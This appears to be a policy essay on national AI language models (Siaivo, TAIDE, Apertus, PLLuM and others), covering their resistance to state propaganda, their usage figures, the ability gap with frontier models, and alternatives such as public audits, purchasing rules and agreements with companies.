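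Test results depend partly on who writes the questions. Texty is a Ukrainian outlet, and its partner OpenBabylon makes money adapting models. INSAIT reported its own model's results. Siaivo's expert committee will judge resistance to disinformation in a model that a ministry commissioned. These people are right to worry about Russia, but a test written entirely by them will measure only how well a model resists Russian influence. An inexpensive correction would be for friendly neighbours to write part of each other's tests. For example, Polish and Ukrainian historians could supply questions for each other's models.

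Democracies give people more freedom to publish the results. Klynina, a Ukrainian historian, and Kamińska published the finding that the Ukrainian model Lapa was the weakest against Russian claims. They didn't need its developers' permission, because anyone can download the model. In Taiwan, public ridicule led Academia Sinica to withdraw its model. Public complaints also seem to have changed Yandex's Alice, but they came from officials who wanted the state's answer. The direction of each correction depended on who could put pressure on the developer.

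Models built from a country's own text can also pick up its citizens' prejudices, even without foreign propaganda. *WarBias* (2026) tests for stereotypes about Ukraine's displaced people and its veterans. In Ukrainian, the 12-billion-parameter MamayLM leaned towards the stereotype about displaced people on about 72% of the items, where 50% would be an even split. A larger MamayLM was close to even at 52%, and Lapa, at 58%, was within the margin of error of an even split.

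## What a national model costs, who uses it, and what else would serve

Even if Siaivo or TAIDE passed every test of its answers, it would protect only the people who used it, and so far few people use national models.

### Who uses them

South Korea is the clearest case, because Koreans use chatbots heavily and Korean companies make their own. Jo (2026), in *One in Two People Use It"... Claude Rises Fast Amid ChatGPT's Dominance*, reports WiseApp Retail's estimates of app use for April 2026. ChatGPT's app had 23.45 million monthly users in the country, nearly half the population, and Gemini's had 8.45 million. The most popular Korean assistant, SK Telecom's A., had 1.25 million, and Wrtn, another Korean assistant, had 930,000. Together the two Korean apps had about 5% of the users of the seven largest apps, with people who use more than one app counted once for each.

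Koreans are also willing to pay for chatbots. According to *Foreign AI apps dominate South Korea's market as homegrown services remain absent* (Park, 2026), South Korea ranks second in the world by revenue from AI apps, but all the top-ranked generative AI apps on iPhones there in the first five months of 2026 were foreign.

*How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, estimates from web traffic that 28% of people in 37 countries visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in January 2026, up from 18% a year earlier. The analysis leaves out other chatbots because almost all their users also use one of these three. Singapore, which pays for SEA-LION, had the highest rate, at 63%. The Netherlands was close to 50%. Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* reports that five organisations began testing the Dutch national model, GPT-NL,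 in late February, and that a wider commercial release is planned for the second half of the year. The OECD's 37 countries don't include Ukraine or Taiwan.

Most of the available usage figures for released national models are download counts. *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, from Swissinfo, reports that Switzerland's Apertus passed four million downloads in its first year, and the makers of Poland's Bielik claim 2.8 million, according to *Bielik*. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen had about two billion in seven months. A download can lead to a working product or an abandoned experiment, so the 70 or so outside deployments that the Apertus team knows of are better evidence of use.

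Apertus was released without its own chat page, so ordinary people can chat with it on a website called Public AI, as SwissCommunity notes. RankmyAI, which ranks AI tools, placed that site between about 6,000th and 18,000th from November 2025 to October 2026. ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in June, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026).

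Calling Apertus a failure for this reason would be unfair. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, told Swissinfo that it was meant for companies and researchers to build on, not to rival ChatGPT. People who use a translation tool built on Apertus don't appear in any count of chatbot users. But a government that wants to protect its citizens from an adversary's claims needs a model to answer the questions they now ask ChatGPT.

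Suppose again that 330 of every million chatbot answers repeated a planted story. If a national model that never made this mistake answered 3% of the questions, it would prevent about 10 of those 330. If the foreign chatbots instead repeated planted stories a tenth less often, that would prevent 33.

The national model may do even less good than that, because the people most likely to switch to it probably already distrust foreign accounts of their country.

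### When the state chooses the model

A ministry can give a model millions of potential users by adding it to an existing public app. In Poland, the national model PLLuM answers questions about public services in mObywatel, the state's app. *Virtual assistant in mObywatel* (2026), an entry in an OECD database, describes the assistant as a verified alternative to general-purpose chatbots for official matters. The app had more than 12 million users by May 2026, according to the Polish government's *Expanding Digital Public Services Through "mObywatel"*, but that figure counts people who use the app for any purpose, including their digital identity card. Notes from Poland (2025) reports that the government set aside 19 million zloty to bring PLLuM into public administration, more than the 14.5 million it had allocated to develop it.

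Ukraine has had similar success without a national model. Its digital ministry says 3 million people used the AI agent in the Diia app in the month after its May 2026 launch, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month*. People used it because they needed a document. At launch it could produce residence records for adults and children and take payment for traffic fines.

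The state can therefore guarantee use most easily where disputed facts seldom come up. Schools, courts and some ministries are exceptions. Pupils have to study the war. Ukrainian courts try people accused of collaborating with the occupation authorities, and a model that summarised the evidence as though those authorities were an ordinary government could affect a verdict. An official who asks for a briefing on a neighbouring country's claims may pass the answer to a minister. A few thousand users in these places could justify more care than a million people using a model to pay fines.

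Compulsory use has limits, however. Pupils who have to use the state's tutor in class can still use ChatGPT on their phones, and officials may do the same if the approved tool is poor. Requiring a single model also makes it harder to notice its government's slant by comparing it with other models. And a school can require an unmodified Gemma as easily as Siaivo, so the benefit of compulsory use doesn't depend on building a national model.

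Some public bodies choose a national model because it suits their work. The Swiss canton of Ticino is moving its translation of administrative documents to Apertus, which it runs itself. EPFL, one of the institutes that built the model, lists Italian, German, Romanian and Ukrainian among the languages employees need in *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents that it would rather not send to an American company.

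### The gap in ability

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into a single index. In August 2026, the four models competing to become South Korea's national model all scored above 31 on it, according to Lee's *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). The best of them, Motif 3, scored 47 and ranked tenth in the world. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported scores of 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.

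Motif 3 was close to the leaders, but the evaluators dropped it because it did worse on usability. South Korea has more chips, money and engineers for this work than Ukraine or Latvia. India's results are probably closer to what most countries can expect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave a score of 18 to the larger of two Indian models, which a start-up trained from scratch with state-subsidised computing.

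The leading models have since improved. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a harder version of its index, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, GPT-6 Astra 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 50. These scores aren't comparable with those from August. The best open-weight family is 12 points behind the leader on the new version, up from 3 on the old one. Some of the wider gap may come from the change in tests, since 60% of the index now relies on questions or answers that developers can't see in advance.

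According to Lee, South Korea's science minister now says that the country's project, which originally aimed for 95% of the leading models' performance, should bring Korean models closer to the open-weight models that people use worldwide. Choi Kyoung-jin, a professor at Gachon University, told her that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". A government needs a reason other than quality to build a model if it only hopes to approach the quality of models it can download for free.

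Apertus shows how a gap in ability limits use. Federico Magnolfi, of the Swiss company Artificialy, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Artificialy often prefers Apertus for translation, but says it is weaker than other open models at tasks that take several steps, such as comparing flights and booking one, which many people now expect an assistant to do.

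Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in ZüriCityGPT, a tool that answers questions from the city's published information. Apertus 1.5 still lagged behind commercial models on faithfulness, the measure Liip considers most important, which is how far the sources support every part of an answer. This weakness bears directly on foreign influence, because the usual plan for a small national model is to have trusted archives supply the facts, and that works only if the model sticks to them. Liip also found that version 1.5 refuses more readily when it lacks information. This is safer than giving unsupported answers, but it can send people elsewhere. When SwissCommunity asked how many armed police Zurich has, the tool running on Apertus could not help, while the one running on GPT gave an estimate of about 1,700.

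National models outperform foreign ones in some cases. In early tests, TildeOpen performed 24% better in Latvian than OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Research Latvia's *World-Class AI Model for European Languages Developed in Latvia*, although GPT-4o dates from 2024. Tilde says the model was mainly a scientific achievement until the company adapted it for a translation service.

More ability doesn't make a model more resistant to propaganda. In the study by Waight and colleagues, larger commercial models showed a wider gap between their Chinese and English answers about Beijing. So the national models' lower scores are a poor guide to how they would answer a question about Bucha. The scores still matter to the case for building these models because they affect whether people use them.

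South Korea plans to launch a free public AI service on 15 December 2026, which will be the best test yet of whether people will use a domestic chatbot. The service runs on domestic models, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Its operators are groups led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, two phone companies and the owner of the country's main messaging app, so they already reach most Koreans. The government is supplying 512 advanced Nvidia chips this year, according to Nam's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026). That is about one for every 100,000 people, too few if the service becomes popular.

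AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026) reports the science minister's claim that the service will be almost 90% as good as some foreign companies' paid ones, but doesn't explain how this was measured. ChatGPT also has a free version. President Lee Jae-myung suggested giving users a "data dividend" in return for records of how they use the service, which may attract them more than the price. Lee justified the project as a way to keep Korean data from leaking abroad, citing a breach involving Anthropic's Mythos model.

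### Other remedies

The alternatives to building a national model differ in whether they block influence through text in the training data, pages that a chatbot fetches, or a hostile government's power over the company that makes the model.

A government can publish reliable text in its language under terms that let any developer use it. Taiwan does this under its standard licence. *Taiwan AI Training Corpus*, from the Ministry of Digital Affairs, describes worked examples that the ministry and the intellectual property office prepared to show agencies how to release material without infringing copyright. Publishing text costs little more than staff time and some licence fees, and a national model would need the same text anyway. The Llama 2 experiment by Waight and colleagues is strong evidence that a modest amount of added text can change a model's answers. There is much less evidence that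 large companies will use the text a small country gives them, as Estonia found with Meta.

Archives also don't help a model answer questions about recent events, such as whether Russia holds a village that its Defence Ministry said it had captured the day before. For those questions, a government would do better to help pay for local reporting that crawlers may copy, provided that it doesn't interfere in editorial decisions.

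Operators can block known propaganda sites from search results at almost no cost. The Global Disinformation Index's small test on Claude suggests that the sites' claims can still appear on other pages, but blocking at least stops a chatbot from linking to RT under a heading such as "sources".

EU law might already bar chatbots from passing on content from some Russian outlets. Since March 2022 a regulation has forbidden operators to broadcast content from listed outlets, including RT and Sputnik, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it. This wording may be broad enough to cover a chatbot that hands over an RT article on request, as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok did when Reporters Without Borders asked them. It is much less clear whether the regulation covers a chatbot that takes one statement from RT, names the source and warns that nobody has confirmed it. No court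 seems to have decided either question, and national authorities enforce EU sanctions, so Germany and Hungary could reach different answers.

The word "sanctioned" can also mislead, because some sanctions only freeze an organisation's assets, which forbids paying it but not quoting it. Nilsson-Julien reports that chatbots cite an EU-sanctioned outlet, the Foundation to Battle Injustice, but this doesn't establish whether the citations are illegal. It is also unclear whether the broadcasting ban applies to training data, although Tilde's developers removed the sanctioned sites from theirs partly on legal grounds.

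Guidance from the European Commission would clear up much of this. It would need to let chatbots quote a banned outlet in order to rebut it, because a chatbot that isn't allowed to mention what RT said about Bucha can't explain to a user why it is false.

**Public audits.** Greene and Shapiro argue that civic groups and journalists should be able to run large, repeated tests of chatbots. Because software writes the questions, an audit can track a single election. They are working with Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese group that studies Chinese influence operations, to measure how often models repeated narratives linked to the Chinese Communist Party during Taiwan's 2026 election. This should help fill the largest gap in the evidence on Taiwan, but they have not yet reported results. In a similar audit of voting information for the 2026 American election, every major commercial model did much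 worse in Spanish than in English. Such failures don't require planted propaganda. The companies that make these models are American, so even a large group of voters in a company's own country can't count on it to notice the problem.

An audit does not fix a model by itself. Companies dislike bad publicity, but there is little evidence of how often a published audit leads them to fix a model. Greene and Shapiro, who built the tool, say audits like theirs would cost a tiny fraction of the money that flows into AI every day. They must be right, and one audit covers every widely used model at once.

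**Purchasing rules.** A government can refuse to buy a chatbot for schools or ministries until the seller shows how it answers a published set of questions in each language that citizens use. Current rules tend to be based on where a model comes from. The Dutch government, for example, wants its offices to use open-source or European models to avoid risky dependence (NL Digital Government, 2026). TNO, the research organisation that helps to build GPT-NL, warns in *Open and European language models* (2026) that these terms have no agreed definitions and that suppliers largely classify themselves. Buyers also can't learn much about a model's answers from either label, as the poor results of France's Mistral show.

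A rule based on test results would keep a model like Alice out of a Latvian school without naming Russia. Tanner and colleagues also want contracts to make it easy to switch suppliers, and without that a failed test would have little effect. These rules would affect only public services, unless a company decides it is simpler to fix the model for everyone.

**Shared models.** Several countries can split the cost of one model whose training text they can all inspect. Apertus already serves this purpose to some extent. AI Singapore has adapted it for a version of SEA-LION, and Leslie Teo, who works there, told Swissinfo that the choice mattered for research in which "you need to know exactly what data was used". Teo also said that full openness rules out some data and so makes a model less capable. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes Alpha Chat,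 which Current AI built on Apertus in seven weeks. Current AI was founded at the 2025 AI summit in Paris and is seeking $2.5 billion over five years for a public alternative to commercial AI.

Sharing a model between countries would make it harder for one government to insert its own views. Polish and Ukrainian officials, for example, would not agree on a flattering account of Volhynia, though they might agree to have the model avoid the subject. But a shared model would compete with ChatGPT for users, as a national one does.

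**Agreements with companies.** Only this approach reaches people who already use ChatGPT and Gemini. A government could ask a company to test each new model in its language before release, take error reports from named local experts, and publish how long it took to fix the errors. OpenAI has advised South Korea both to build domestic capability and to work with the leading foreign developers. OpenAI profits from the second recommendation, but a country can follow both at modest cost.

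A government might ask for more than corrections, as the United Arab Emirates reportedly did when it sought a version of ChatGPT consistent with the monarchy's politics. Publishing the agreement would reduce that risk. A small country also has little bargaining power unless it negotiates jointly with others.

| Remedy | Text in training data | Pages fetched for an answer | Hostile power over the maker | Cost | Evidence |
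|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open text | Helps if developers use it | Helps on subjects it covers | No help | Low | Added text changes answers; unclear whether large companies take it |
| Blocking known sites | Helps, but copies remain | Removes the sites, less often the claims | No help | Very low | One small test |
| Public audits | Find faults | Find faults | Find faults | Low | Good at measuring; little on whether companies respond |
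| Purchasing rules | Help in public services | Help in public services | Keep the model out of public services | Low | Untried for propaganda |
| Shared model | Helps its users | Little help, same web | Protects its users | High, but divided | Working examples; no tests on hostile claims |
| Agreements with companies | Help most users | Help most users | No help | Low to moderate | Few agreements; results unpublished |
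| National model | Helps its users, depending on the base | Little help, same web | Protects its users | From about $1 million to over $50 million | Mixed results for adapted models |

### Where only national control would help

A government can usually avoid a hostile maker's model without building its own. Taiwan can keep DeepSeek out of its ministries by choosing a different model, as TAIDE's developers did. Avoiding Chinese models may become more expensive, since the leading open-weight models in October came from the Chinese companies Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu. If every good model that a government could run on its own computers came from a state it feared, it would have to build one or share the cost with allies. That is not yet the case, because governments can still use Gemma, Apertus or TildeOpen.

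A cut-off in wartime is a more serious worry. Washington showed that access can be cut off when it blocked foreign customers from Anthropic's models in June. A saved copy of an open-weight model would serve a country for the first months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. The saved copy would fall further behind as newer models came out, which would hurt a cyber-defence unit much more than a school. It would also lack the latest news, but search or a government archive could supply that. The computers matter as much as the model, because a supplier that cuts off access to its model can cut off its cloud too.

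A friendly country could also change its position. Suppose Washington recognised Crimea as Russian in a peace settlement, and American companies revised their chatbots' answers to match. Auditors would notice the change, but Ukraine could not claim it was one of the errors the companies had agreed to fix. Ukraine could keep its own answer only in models it ran itself, and a downloaded copy of Gemma with Ukrainian instructions would be enough.

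Downloading a model doesn't give a country the ability to make the next one. If Google, Meta and the Chinese companies all stopped releasing open-weight models, a country could keep up only if it, or an ally willing to share, had engineers who had trained a model before. Siaivo's small trial model was partly meant to give Ukrainian engineers that experience.
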